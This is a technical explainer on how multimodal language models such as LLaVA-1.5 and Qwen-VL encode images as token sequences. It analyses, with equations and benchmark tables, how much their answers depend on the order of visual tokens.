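# How sensitivity to visual token order differs across multimodal model designs

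## How an image becomes a sequence of tokens

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text and replies in text. Its builders usually start with an existing language model and add parts that convert an image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), the only kind of input a language model can process. Text is already a sequence of words, but the pieces of an image are arranged in two dimensions and have no inherent order, so the builders must choose one. How much that choice affects the answers depends on how the design passes the image to the language model.

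LLaVA-1.5 (2023) is a convenient example because it is simple and many experiments on token order use it. It is weak by the standards of 2026, but newer models still use its layout. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi et al., 2026) lists Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Molmo among the models that take the same approach.

### From pixels to visual tokens

In LLaVA-1.5, a vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors, a connector converts these into the language model's input format, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) joined two existing models, the encoder CLIP-ViT-L-336px and the language model Vicuna.

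In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs from the internet. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP that is a Vision Transformer, the architecture Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020).

A Vision Transformer begins by cutting the image into square patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels and patches of side $P$ give

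$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. LLaVA-1.5 works at 336 by 336 pixels with patches of 14 by 14, so the grid has 24 rows and 24 columns, and $N = 576$. Photographs are seldom square; the training set-up in *OnceSelect* (2026) pads them until they are. Each patch contains 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values apiece, 588 numbers in all, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The patches then line up in raster order: row by row from the top, left to right within each row.

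At this stage, a patch's vector doesn't record where the patch was in the image. The encoder therefore adds to it a learned vector specific to that place in the grid. Together, these added vectors are the encoder position code. LLaVA-1.5 has 577 of them, one for each patch and one for a "class token", an extra input in which the encoder summarises the whole image. LLaVA-1.5 passes on the 576 patch vectors and drops the summary. Nothing in the design specifies that place 25 is directly below place 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the encoder has to learn all such relations from data. It evidently does, since distinct rows and columns appear when *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) projects LLaVA-1.5's position vectors onto a plane.

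The encoder passes the vectors through 24 layers, in which each patch can draw on every other. LLaVA-1.5 takes its features from the second-to-last layer. Each of the 576 resulting vectors still corresponds to one patch but also reflects its surroundings. In *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024) gave the language model only one group of neighbouring tokens at a time and found that scores varied from group to group, which they read as evidence that the tokens hold mainly local information.

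The connector then turns the encoder's features into visual tokens. The original LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single learned matrix, $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ stands for the features and $H_v$ for the tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network that maps each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the size of a word vector in the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. In both models, the connector processes each vector separately with the same weights, so it moves no information between patches and adds no position code of its own.

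The result is 576 visual tokens, vectors that each represent one part of the image. They come before the question, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, and Vicuna's 32 layers process visual tokens and words as one sequence. A twenty-token question would make up about three per cent of that sequence. The share can be smaller in later models such as LLaVA-NeXT, the successor, which produces up to 2,880 visual tokens per image in the configuration used in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026).

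### Attention and the causal mask

Vision encoder and language model are both transformers, the architecture of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. In a transformer, tokens exchange information through attention. Each token produces three vectors by multiplication with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token meets the keys of all the others, and the better the match, the more of the other token's value flows into the first. With the tokens as rows of a matrix $H$, and $Q = HW_Q$, $K = HW_K$, $V = HW_V$, the operation is

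$$\operatorname{Attn}(H) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V .$$

Row $i$ of $QK^\top$ holds the dot products of token $i$'s query with every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of a key, keeps these scores from growing with the dimension. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for token $i$ is the average of the values, weighted by row $i$. A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel.

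The matrix $M$ is the mask, which vision encoders omit. A typical language model uses a causal mask, in which $M_{ij} = 0$ when token $j$ is at or before token $i$, and $M_{ij} = -\infty$ when $j$ comes later, which gives $j$ a weight of zero. The model is trained to predict the next token, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the mask it could copy the token it is supposed to predict.

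That reason does not apply to images, because the model does not have to predict visual tokens, but LLaVA-1.5 still applies the mask to them. The top-left patch can attend only to itself, while the bottom-right patch can attend to all 576 patches. Shapourian and colleagues call this restriction arbitrary, and their own model lets image tokens attend in both directions. The words of the question come after the image, so they can attend to every visual token, whatever order those tokens are in.

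Suppose now that there is no mask and that no token carries any position information. The output for token $i$ is

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}\; v_j}{\sum_j e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}} .$$

Both sums run over all tokens, and the order of the terms does not affect a sum. If two patches swap places in the list, their outputs also swap places, but every patch's output stays the same. The layers between the attention operations treat each token separately and identically, so the network handles its input as an unordered set, however many layers it has.

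Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer without any position code, so that it received what they call a "bag of patches", and compared it with versions that had one. On ImageNet, a standard test of naming what a photograph shows, the bag of patches reached 61.4% and the ordinary one-dimensional code 64.2%. Two more elaborate codes, one with separate parts for row and column and one based on the offset between patches, both reached 64.0%. The paper calls the gap between having a code and having none large, but it could also be seen as small. The network with no information about where patches lay was still nearly as accurate as the others, presumably because fur and feathers identify an animal in any arrangement. Position would matter more for reading a bar chart.

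The causal mask breaks the symmetry. A token at position 10 averages over ten tokens and one at position 500 over five hundred, so the result depends in part on position. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes that a decoder, meaning a transformer with a causal mask, such as a language model, can in principle detect position without an explicit code. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over every token it may attend to, and the first token, the special one that opens every prompt, carries the number 1 while all others carry 0. The token at position $t$ then receives $1/t$, and later layers can recover $t$ from that.

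### Rotary position embedding

Each token in the language model, including each image token, has a position id. In LLaVA-1.5 the ids count upwards through the sequence, as they did in the text-only model before it. Models usually apply these ids through rotary position embedding, or RoPE, from *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021). RoPE rotates each query and each key by an angle proportional to the token's id. It does not rotate the values, so position affects how strongly one token attends to another but not the information passed between them.

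For vectors with two components, the rotation for position id $m$ is

$$R_m = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta \\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

Take a query $q$ at id $m$ and a key $k$ at id $n$. Their score, before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, is

$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_m^\top R_n\, k = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k .$$

The last step holds because transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, so turning back by $m\theta$ and forward by $n\theta$ amounts to one turn by $(n-m)\theta$. The score therefore equals $\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos(\varphi + (n-m)\theta)$, where $\varphi$ is the angle from $q$ to $k$ before any rotation. The ids affect the score only through their difference, so adding 1,000 to every id would change no score. *Rotary embeddings*, an explanatory post by the research group EleutherAI, starts instead by requiring that the score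 depend on position only through $m - n$, and derives that the angle must grow by the same amount with each step.

Real queries and keys have many more than two components. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes how RoPE splits a vector of $d$ components into $d/2$ pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, $\theta_j = b^{-2j/d}$ for $j = 0, 1, \dots$, where $b$ is typically 10,000. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per position, and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring positions, while the slow pairs capture long distances.

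Su and colleagues also report that the dependence between tokens decays as the distance between them grows. They support this with a mathematical upper bound on the score, which tends to shrink with distance. The bound limits how high a distant token can score, but a trained model can still give a distant token a higher score than a nearer one.

### Where position can enter

Information about a patch's location can thus reach the answer by three routes. The first is the encoder position code, which is added to the patch vectors and carried into the language model by the visual tokens. The second is the position ids in the language model, where RoPE adjusts attention scores according to the differences between ids. The third is the token order, which determines, through the causal mask, which visual tokens can attend to which. Software normally assigns ids by counting along the sequence, so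 order and ids change together unless an experimenter separates them. The encoder position code stays with its patch when the tokens are reordered.

The three routes differ in how well they represent a flat image. The encoder can learn a code with rows and columns. The ids of LLaVA-1.5 have no such freedom. If rows $r$ and columns $c$ run from 0 to 23 and the first visual token has id $s$, then raster order gives the patch at $(r, c)$ the id

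$$p(r,c) = s + 24r + c .$$

When a grid 24 patches wide is flattened row by row, a patch's position in the sequence differs by 1 from that of its right-hand neighbour and by 24 from that of the patch directly below, although both are adjacent to it in the image. The last patch of one row and the first patch of the next also differ by 1, even though they are at opposite edges of the image.

| Pair of patches | Steps apart in the grid | Difference of position ids |
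|---|---|---|
| Side by side in a row | 1 | 1 |
| One directly below the other | 1 | 24 |
| End of a row and start of the next | 24 | 1 |
| Top-left and bottom-right corners | 46 | 575 |

The middle column counts horizontal plus vertical steps, which *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) proposes as the distance measure instead of the raster count. The fastest-rotating pair of components turns by one radian between horizontal neighbours and by 24 radians, nearly four full circles, between vertical ones. *CoMemo* (2025) calls this loss of the two-dimensional layout "dimensional collapse".

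Image patches also differ in their distance from the question. In raster order, the first word after the image is 1 position away from the bottom-right patch and 576 from the top-left one, regardless of what the picture shows. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) reverses the scan in one experiment, which puts the lower part of the image farthest from the question.

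### Four ways to hand over the image

LLaVA-1.5 is an example of a decoder-only model with one-dimensional positions. It turns each image patch into a token, places these tokens in the same sequence as the words, and numbers the whole sequence consecutively.

*Qwen2-VL* (2024) also places visual tokens in the word sequence, but gives each token three position ids, for time, height and width. This scheme is called multimodal rotary position embedding (M-RoPE).

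Other models put a resampler between the encoder and the language model. In the Q-Former of *BLIP-2* (2023), 32 learned queries gather information from the image features, and the language model receives the 32 resulting vectors instead of the patches.

Flamingo is the best-known model that reads images through cross-attention. Separate attention layers take their queries from the text tokens and their keys and values from the image, so the visual vectors never join the text sequence.

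In an early experiment, Lee and colleagues randomly shuffled the 576 visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 before they entered the language model, and none of its ten benchmark scores fell by more than 3.5 points. The same shuffle lowered the score of LLaVA-OneVision, a later model of the same design, from 93.5 to 58.3 on questions about charts. The shuffle changed both the token order and the id of each patch but left the encoder position code intact, so neither result alone shows where the model gets its information about layout. Comparing the four designs therefore requires determining which of these sources of position each design's answers depend on, and whether the order of the visual tokens should matter to it at all.

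## What it means to depend on token order

Lee and colleagues concluded from their shuffling experiment that models of the LLaVA family are "permutation invariant". In mathematics, the term means that reordering the inputs never changes the output. Shuffling did change the scores of LLaVA-1.5 by a few points, so the model tolerates reordering but is not strictly invariant to it. The degree of tolerance has to be measured by experiment, whereas exact invariance follows from the architecture and can be proved or ruled out with a short calculation.

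### Invariance and equivariance

Let the $N$ visual tokens be the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, so that $PX$ contains the same rows in a different order. A function $f$ is permutation invariant if

$$f(PX) = f(X) \quad \text{for every } P,$$

and permutation equivariant if

$$f(PX) = P\,f(X) \quad \text{for every } P .$$

Averaging all rows is invariant to their order. Doubling every row is equivariant, because reordering the rows before or after doubling gives the same result. Returning the first row is neither invariant nor equivariant.

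A chain of equivariant steps is itself equivariant. If $f$ and $g$ are equivariant, then $f(g(PX)) = f(P\,g(X)) = P\,f(g(X))$. If the last step is invariant instead, the $P$ disappears and the whole chain is invariant. This makes it possible to analyse a long network one part at a time.

Changing the visual order in a multimodal model moves only the visual tokens. The answer comes from the text tokens, so exact invariance to visual order means that reordering the visual tokens leaves every text token's vector unchanged. The visual tokens' vectors may change places inside the network, but their values must stay the same.

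The literature uses "invariant" and "equivariant" loosely. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, describes attention without a mask as permutation invariant. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) more precisely describes the layer as a whole as equivariant, and the output for any one token as invariant to the order of the others.

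### Three edits

Every visual token has content, a place in the sequence and a position id. Suppose an image consists of three tokens, A, B and C, with position ids 5, 6 and 7. An experimenter can swap A and C in three ways.

| Edit | Sequence afterwards, with ids | Which visual tokens attend to which | Id of each token | Encoder position code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A5, B6, C7 | – | – | – |
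| Full shuffle | C5, B6, A7 | changes | changes | stays with the token |
| Order-only edit | C7, B6, A5 | changes | stays | stays with the token |
| Id-only edit | A7, B6, C5 | stays | changes | stays with the token |

The full shuffle is the easiest edit to make, because the experimenter only has to permute the vectors just before the language model, and the software numbers them in their new order. An order-only edit takes more work because the experimenter has to supply the ids explicitly. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, ran order-only edits, id-only edits and the two combined, which amounts to a full shuffle. In Qwen3-VL, which also feeds intermediate encoder features into the early layers of the language model, they had to move those features along with their tokens.

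Some outcomes are certain in advance. If all visual tokens can attend to one another, an order-only edit has no effect, and a full shuffle has the same effect as the id-only edit. If the model uses no position ids, the id-only edit has no effect. In a causal model with RoPE, both the order-only and id-only edits can have an effect, and the effect of the full shuffle need not equal the sum of the two.

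In a model with one-dimensional positions, order-only and id-only edits also make some visual tokens attend to keys with higher ids than their own. This never happens in training, because ids normally rise along the sequence. A full shuffle avoids the problem because the ids still rise. M-RoPE training already includes part of this pattern. In raster order, a patch attends to patches further right in earlier rows, but never to patches in lower rows. A changed answer after an order-only or id-only edit may therefore come from the unfamiliar input and have little to do with the information that the edit removed.

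### Shuffling patches and shuffling tokens

Some experiments cut up the image and rearrange the pieces before the encoder processes them. This is a different test from shuffling the visual tokens.

Let $X$ now be the patch vectors, $E$ the encoder position code and $f$ a vision encoder without a mask. The encoder receives $X + E$. Since it treats its inputs as a set apart from the code they contain,

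$$f\big(P(X+E)\big) = P\,f(X+E).$$

The right-hand side of the equation shuffles the encoder's outputs, which is equivalent to moving the input patches together with their original position codes. Each token still reflects where its patch was in the picture and what surrounded it. Rearranging the picture instead produces $f(PX+E)$, in which each patch gets the code for its new position and the encoder processes a different image.

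The two tests also differ in how a good model should respond. Cutting up a bar chart and reassembling it wrongly may change the correct answer or leave the question without one, so a model that reads charts properly should be affected. Shuffled visual tokens still contain the original chart, so a model could in principle answer as before.

Lee and colleagues ran both tests. In the picture test, they shuffled image tiles in grids of 2, 4, 8 and 14 tiles a side on four benchmarks. LLaVA-OneVision was sensitive to the shuffling on MathVista (math questions about figures) and AI2D (questions about diagrams). LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT lost very little accuracy on MathVista. This is weak evidence of robustness, because LLaVA-1.5 answered "1" to 81% of the free-form questions, and shuffling doesn't affect accuracy when a model gives the same answer regardless of the image. The finest grid may damage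 the contents of patches as well as their layout. It cuts an image of 336 pixels a side into 24-pixel tiles, which don't line up with the 14-pixel patches, so the cuts run through patches.

The same algebra suggests another experiment, in which the pixels stay where they are and only the encoder's position codes change places:

$$f(X+PE) = P\,f(P^{-1}X+E).$$

The encoder then produces tokens as if the picture had been rearranged, but they enter the language model in their original order. Cui and colleagues used this to mirror an image without changing any pixels. The result only approximates a true mirror image, because the pixels within each patch keep their orientation.

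### Which parts preserve the symmetry

The connector of LLaVA-1.5 is equivariant because it processes each token separately. A transformer's feed-forward blocks, normalisation and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) are equivariant for the same reason.

Other connectors combine neighbouring vectors. Qwen2.5-VL merges each block of 2 by 2 vectors into one visual token, which makes the result depend on which vectors are adjacent. For example, a simpler merger that averages the values 1, 2, 3, 4 in pairs gives 1.5 and 3.5. If the 2 and the 3 are exchanged, the averages become 2 and 3, which are not a reordering of 1.5 and 3.5. Merging is therefore neither invariant nor equivariant to permutations of its inputs. In Qwen2.5-VL, only permutations that move whole blocks and keep the arrangement within each block leave the merged tokens unchanged except for their order.

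A convolution has the same property. In one dimension it might compute

$$y_i = w_{-1}x_{i-1} + w_0 x_i + w_1 x_{i+1},$$

with a fixed weight for each neighbour. Shifting the whole row shifts the output, apart from the edges. Any other rearrangement gives $x_i$ new neighbours, and the outputs take values that did not occur before. With connectors like these it makes a great difference whether the shuffle comes before or after them. A shuffle before the connector creates visual tokens that blend unrelated parts of the image, while a shuffle after it leaves each token as it was.

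Attention can be fully invariant. Suppose the queries $Q$ come from somewhere other than the image, for example from the words or from a set of learned vectors, and the image supplies the keys $K$ and the values $V$. Reordering the image tokens turns $K$ into $PK$ and $V$ into $PV$, and

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q(PK)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)PV
= \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)P^\top P\,V
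= \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

Reordering the tokens with a permutation matrix $P$ moves the attention weights together with their values, and because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix, the output for a given query stays the same. This holds as long as no key gets a position from its place in the list. Position information already inside the tokens doesn't affect the result, because it moves with them. If the layer instead adds a code for "slot 1" to whichever token comes first, the result no longer holds.

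In self-attention, the queries come from the same tokens as the keys and values, so permuting the tokens by $P$ also permutes the output by $P$. The survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) proves this property, called equivariance, for a single layer, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends it by induction to any number of layers.

### How a causal mask reveals order

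A causal mask makes self-attention depend on token order even without position codes. In a small example, an image has three visual tokens with values 1, 2 and 6. There is no residual connection, and attention is uniform, so each token takes the average of the tokens it may attend to. A text token after the image averages the three visual tokens.

| Order and mask | Text token reads in layer 1 | Visual tokens after layer 1 | Text token reads in layer 2 |
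|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6, causal | 3 | 1, 1.5, 3 | 1.83 |
| 6, 2, 1, causal | 3 | 6, 4, 3 | 4.33 |
| Either order, two-way | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

In the first layer the text token takes the average of 1, 2 and 6, which is 3 in any order. Each visual token averages itself and the visual tokens before it. In the order 1, 2, 6 the first token stays at 1, the second becomes $(1+2)/2 = 1.5$, and the third becomes 3. In the second layer the text token averages these results to get $(1+1.5+3)/3 = 1.83$. In the order 6, 2, 1 the visual tokens become 6, 4 and 3, and their average is 4.33. With two-way attention every visual token becomes 3, so the second-layer average is also 3 in any order. A residual connection would add 3 to both of the second-layer averages from one-way attention, making them 4.83 and 7.33, so the difference between them would remain.

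Written out as weights, the text token in the second layer reads

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j x_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=j}^{N}\frac{1}{i}.$$

For three tokens, the weights are about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Early tokens count more because every later token already includes part of them. By the same arithmetic, the top-left patch among LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens would get about seven times an equal share, and the bottom-right patch would get 1/576 of one. These weights depend only on token order. The imbalance in trained models should be far smaller because they attend selectively and have residual connections.

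The example also shows how order affects the answer. The text token can attend to all visual tokens in any arrangement, so reordering them can change the answer only through the information the visual tokens take from one another. This cannot happen in a single-layer model. *Position Coupling* (2024), a paper on teaching transformers arithmetic, states as a proposition that a one-layer decoder with no position codes predicts the same next token for any reordering of its input that keeps the last token in place.

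This changes with two layers, and Irie explains why in terms of sets. In the first layer, the last token draws on the same set, {a, b, c}, whether the sequence is a, b, c or b, a, c. In the second layer it draws on three summaries, and the first covers {a} in one sequence and {b} in the other. Irie adds that language modellers had known this since 2019, when they trained models of up to 112 layers without position codes, and that later papers rediscovered it. One of these, *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022), found that models without codes were competitive with ordinary ones, and conjectures that each token can infer how many tokens precede it.

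Such traces can appear without training. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, measured how often the vectors of tokens close together in the sequence resemble each other more than the vectors of tokens far apart. Before the first layer, this held about half the time, as expected by chance. After one layer of causal attention, it held more than 80% of the time for most configurations, including models with random weights. Neighbouring tokens average over nearly the same set of predecessors, so their vectors end up similar.

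It is less clear how well a model can use this signal. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports an experiment in which a causal model without position codes learned to favour the start of a sequence but not the end, while models with position codes did learn to favour the end. If the mask worked as a complete position code, the model without position codes should have learned both. A trained model may therefore not recover all the order information that is in principle recoverable from the mask.

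RoPE does not switch the leak off. Suppose the score between the tokens at places $i$ and $j$ depends only on their distance and equals $f(i-j)$. With places counted from 0, the attention weight is then

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}} .$$

The sum in the denominator has $i+1$ terms, so the weight depends on the absolute position $i$ although the score does not. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, estimated the size of this effect in text-only models by removing the mask. Over the first five positions, the mask accounted for 80% of the absolute-position signal in a Qwen model, 62% in a Llama model and 49% in a Mistral model. These estimates assume that the mask's share and the remainder add up. The signal was already small beyond the first 25 tokens, and nearly all of a 576-token image lies beyond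 that point. For images, the growing denominator therefore probably has only a minor effect, and the different sets of preceding tokens probably matter more.

### Conditions for exact invariance

Which masks would be safe? Let $S$ be the matrix of attention scores among the visual tokens in their original order. If the position ids travel with the tokens, reordering the tokens turns $S$ into $PSP^\top$, because each score depends only on the contents and ids of the two tokens involved. The mask $M$ belongs to the places in the sequence and stays put. The weights become

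$$\operatorname{softmax}(PSP^\top + M) = P\,\operatorname{softmax}(S + P^\top M P)\,P^\top .$$

Permuting the visual tokens only reorders the original attention weights if the mask $M$ between those tokens satisfies $P^\top M P = M$ for every permutation $P$. Since some permutation carries any pair of different tokens to any other pair, all entries of $M$ off the diagonal must be equal. This leaves two useful masks, one that lets every visual token attend to every other and one that lets each attend to itself and no other visual token. Each text token must also be able to attend to all the visual tokens or to none, and all visual tokens must be able to attend to the same text tokens. A causal mask meets these requirements for text and fails only among the visual tokens.

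A decoder is therefore exactly invariant to visual token order if each visual token keeps its position id when reordered and the mask treats all visual tokens alike. By induction over the layers, every text token then averages the same vectors with the same weights whatever the order. Neither condition is enough alone. With a causal mask, order still matters even if the tokens keep their ids, as in the example above. A model with two-way attention over the image, such as ZAYA1-VL, is still sensitive to a full shuffle if the software assigns new ids to the shuffled tokens.

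Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, built a decoder of this kind for text so that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question would not depend on the order of the options. They numbered every option from the same starting id, so that the ids don't depend on the order, and they used the restrictive mask, which stops the tokens of one option from attending to those of another. Text needed this mask because, with shared ids and two-way attention, the model could not have matched words to their options. Image patches with distinct ids don't have this problem, so either mask would work for them. Egressy and Stühmer had to train their existing model further before it worked with the new mask and ids.

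Egressy and Stühmer's proof holds for exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. These errors build up over many layers, and Egressy and Stühmer had to run their models at higher numerical precision to guarantee identical outputs.

A model can be invariant to token order and still have access to the image's layout. In an invariant decoder, the encoder's position code and the position ids stay with each token when the tokens are reordered, so the same row and column information is available. The model would give the same answer to a question about left and right in every order, whether or not that answer was correct. Only an invariant decoder with neither the code nor the ids would receive the image as an unordered set of patches.

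### Measuring dependence

Where the conditions fail, order can affect the output, but experiments have to show how much. The usual measure, the drop in accuracy after an edit, is easy to compute but also easy to misread, mainly because many benchmark questions do not require the layout. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained LLaVA-1.5 with its 576 visual tokens averaged into fewer, down to a single token. The largest loss was 8.5 points across GQA and POPE, which ask about the contents of photographs, and CV-Bench 2D, which includes questions about where objects are. If a model can answer from one averaged token, shuffling all 576 can do little to lower its accuracy. Qi and colleagues therefore made a test of 3,000 questions about coloured shapes in random places, such as whether the circle is below the square, so that a model cannot guess the answer from familiar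 scenes or habits of language.

Averages over benchmarks hide large losses. Lee and colleagues report a mean drop of 2.71 for LLaVA-NeXT, although its score on chart questions fell by 31.51 points. Their mean includes a gain of 15.78 on MME, where the model scores almost 1,900. The average drop on the other nine benchmarks is 4.76. Gains and losses can also cancel within a single benchmark. If an edit makes the model get ten more questions wrong and ten others right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed.

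A very large drop in accuracy can also mislead. In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) shuffled the position ids of both words and image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its accuracy fell from 86.65% to 2.92% on What'sUp, a four-option test of simple spatial relations where blind guessing would score 25%. On questions about object attributes, which do not concern location, accuracy fell from 90.79% to 1.63%. A model that had only lost track of the layout would still guess on spatial questions and recognise attributes. The shuffle also scrambled the question, and evidently broke the model's output. Scores below chance are informative only after a mirror edit, where a model that follows the layout should give the opposite answer each time.

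The flip rate is the share of a stated set of questions whose answer changes. It avoids the problem of cancellation, but it depends heavily on which questions are in the set. Cui and colleagues use only questions that the model answers correctly for both the original picture and a truly mirrored one. Otherwise, a model that always answers "left" would have a low flip rate and appear insensitive to the edit. They adopted this subset after their main runs, and it can be small. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it contains 186 of 383 left–right questions.

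The flip rate does not distinguish a reversed answer from a disturbed one, because when the only options are "left" and "right", any change produces the opposite answer. When Cui and colleagues mirrored the columns of the encoder position code, between 83.3% and 95.4% of the answers in their subset changed, depending on the model. This is not clear evidence of reversal, because other rearrangements of the same code also changed many answers. Shifting the columns by half the image width changed 77.6% to 84.0%. Direction does play a part, since the share of answers changed by random permutations was 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points higher when the permutation reversed the order of the two objects than when it kept it. But permutations that kept the order still changed 16.6% to 43.5% of answers.

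Having more answer options makes it easier to tell a systematic reversal from a random change. What'sUp offers "left", "right", "on" and "under", so a left–right answer that changes at random should switch to its opposite one time in three. In the Qwen models, 72% to 91% of changed answers switched to the opposite under the mirror edit, compared with 3% to 39% under random permutations. The contrast was weaker in InternVL3-2B, at 96% under the mirror edit and 40% to 84% under random permutations.

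One can also compare each answer with the one the model gives for an image that has actually been flipped. This agreement rate is stricter than a flip rate because it measures what the answer changed to, and it requires no correct answers. It should be compared with how often the unedited model already gives the same answer to a picture and its mirror image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B does so on 8.6% of left–right questions and the 3B model on 46.0%, mostly because the 3B model answers "left" both times. The 3B model's agreement of 87.5% after the mirror edit therefore means less than the larger model's 93.2%. In the 3B model, every correct "right" changed to "left", but only 62.2% of the correct "left" answers changed, which suggests that the model defaults to "left" when the position code is disturbed.

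Small technical choices can produce results that look like such a habit. Cui and colleagues ran most of their tests in a 16-bit number format, which sometimes gives two options exactly the same score. This happened in 6.1% of the 3B model's results on CV-Bench, and each tie was resolved in favor of the first option, which on that benchmark is always "left" or "above". Their conclusions held when they removed the tied questions, and also when they swapped the options in the models they reran.

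A flip rate near zero is ambiguous when a model can get position information from several sources. If the visual tokens already contain enough information to place the cup to the left of the plate, mirroring the position ids in the language model may change no answers, even if the language model could have used those ids without that information.

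## Decoder-only models with one-dimensional positions

LLaVA-1.5 and its relatives meet neither condition for exact invariance to token order, so a full shuffle can affect any of their answers.

Fully shuffling an image's 576 tokens removes almost all of their original order. Two former neighbours end up $(576+1)/3 \approx 192$ positions apart on average, the same as any other pair. Of the 575 pairs that were consecutive in raster order, about two remain adjacent by chance. In half of all pairs the direction of attention reverses, so the token that used to attend to the other no longer can. The first word after the image still has one visual token at each distance from 1 to 576, but the patch at each distance is now random. A model that relied on this sequence alone for the layout of a picture would have to guess which of two objects is on the left, or which label belongs to which bar.

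### Shuffling tokens in the LLaVA family

Lee and colleagues ran the full shuffle on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, both with 7 billion parameters, and on the stronger LLaVA-OneVision with 8 billion. They used ten benchmarks and five runs. The table gives the scores before and after the shuffle.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP (easily confused pairs of images) | 34.67 → 36.00 | 36.67 → 37.33 | 60.67 → 59.33 |
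| Q-Bench (image quality) | 59.73 → 59.60 | 63.55 → 62.54 | 77.26 → 76.99 |
| MMStar (mixed questions that need the image) | 34.20 → 33.33 | 37.80 → 36.87 | 59.87 → 54.93 |
| MM-Vet (open questions, mixed skills) | 31.50 → 30.40 | 43.50 → 43.40 | 57.80 → 47.60 |
| LLaVA-W (open questions) | 67.50 → 66.20 | 75.50 → 75.80 | 87.40 → 82.30 |
| MathVista (maths with figures) | 24.70 → 21.20 | 32.00 → 21.70 | 61.80 → 53.50 |
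| SQA-IMG (school science) | 65.59 → 65.44 | 62.12 → 62.12 | 94.00 → 89.24 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 16.92 → 14.08 | 66.06 → 34.55 | 93.52 → 58.26 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 53.34 → 52.69 | 64.02 → 64.02 | 81.25 → 75.58 |
| MME (points, not per cent) | 1850.07 → 1874.60 | 1874.42 → 1890.19 | 1982.5 → 1964.3 |
| Mean drop as published | 0.59 | 2.71 | 9.40 |
| Mean drop without MME | 1.02 | 4.76 | 8.42 |

The published mean change for LLaVA-1.5 is unreliable. The paper's introduction gives 0.19 and its table gives 0.59, but neither number follows from the ten scores. For the other two models, the published mean is the plain average of all ten changes. The same calculation for LLaVA-1.5 gives a gain of 1.53, because a 24.53-point rise in its MME score outweighs the other changes. Without MME, the average is a loss of about one point. LLaVA-NeXT's scores on SQA-IMG and AI2D are also odd because neither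 changed at all after shuffling, and random shuffles would rarely leave two benchmark scores unchanged.

"Permutation invariant" does not describe LLaVA-NeXT well, because the model tolerates shuffled visual tokens on some tasks but depends heavily on their order in others. Lee and colleagues base the term on an overall change of 0 to 2% in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. But the shuffle took away nearly half of LLaVA-NeXT's ChartQA score and a third of its MathVista score, leaving it no better at MathVista than the older LLaVA-1.5. On the other seven benchmarks scored out of 100, it never lost more than about a point. LLaVA-OneVision lost something on all ten benchmarks, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its drop is not trivial.

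The term suits LLaVA-1.5 better, though its apparent tolerance is partly due to low accuracy. It started with only 16.92% of chart questions right, so its score had little room to fall. On MathVista, the larger LLaVA-OneVision lost more than twice as many points as LLaVA-1.5, but the losses were similar relative to their starting scores, at 13% and 14% respectively.

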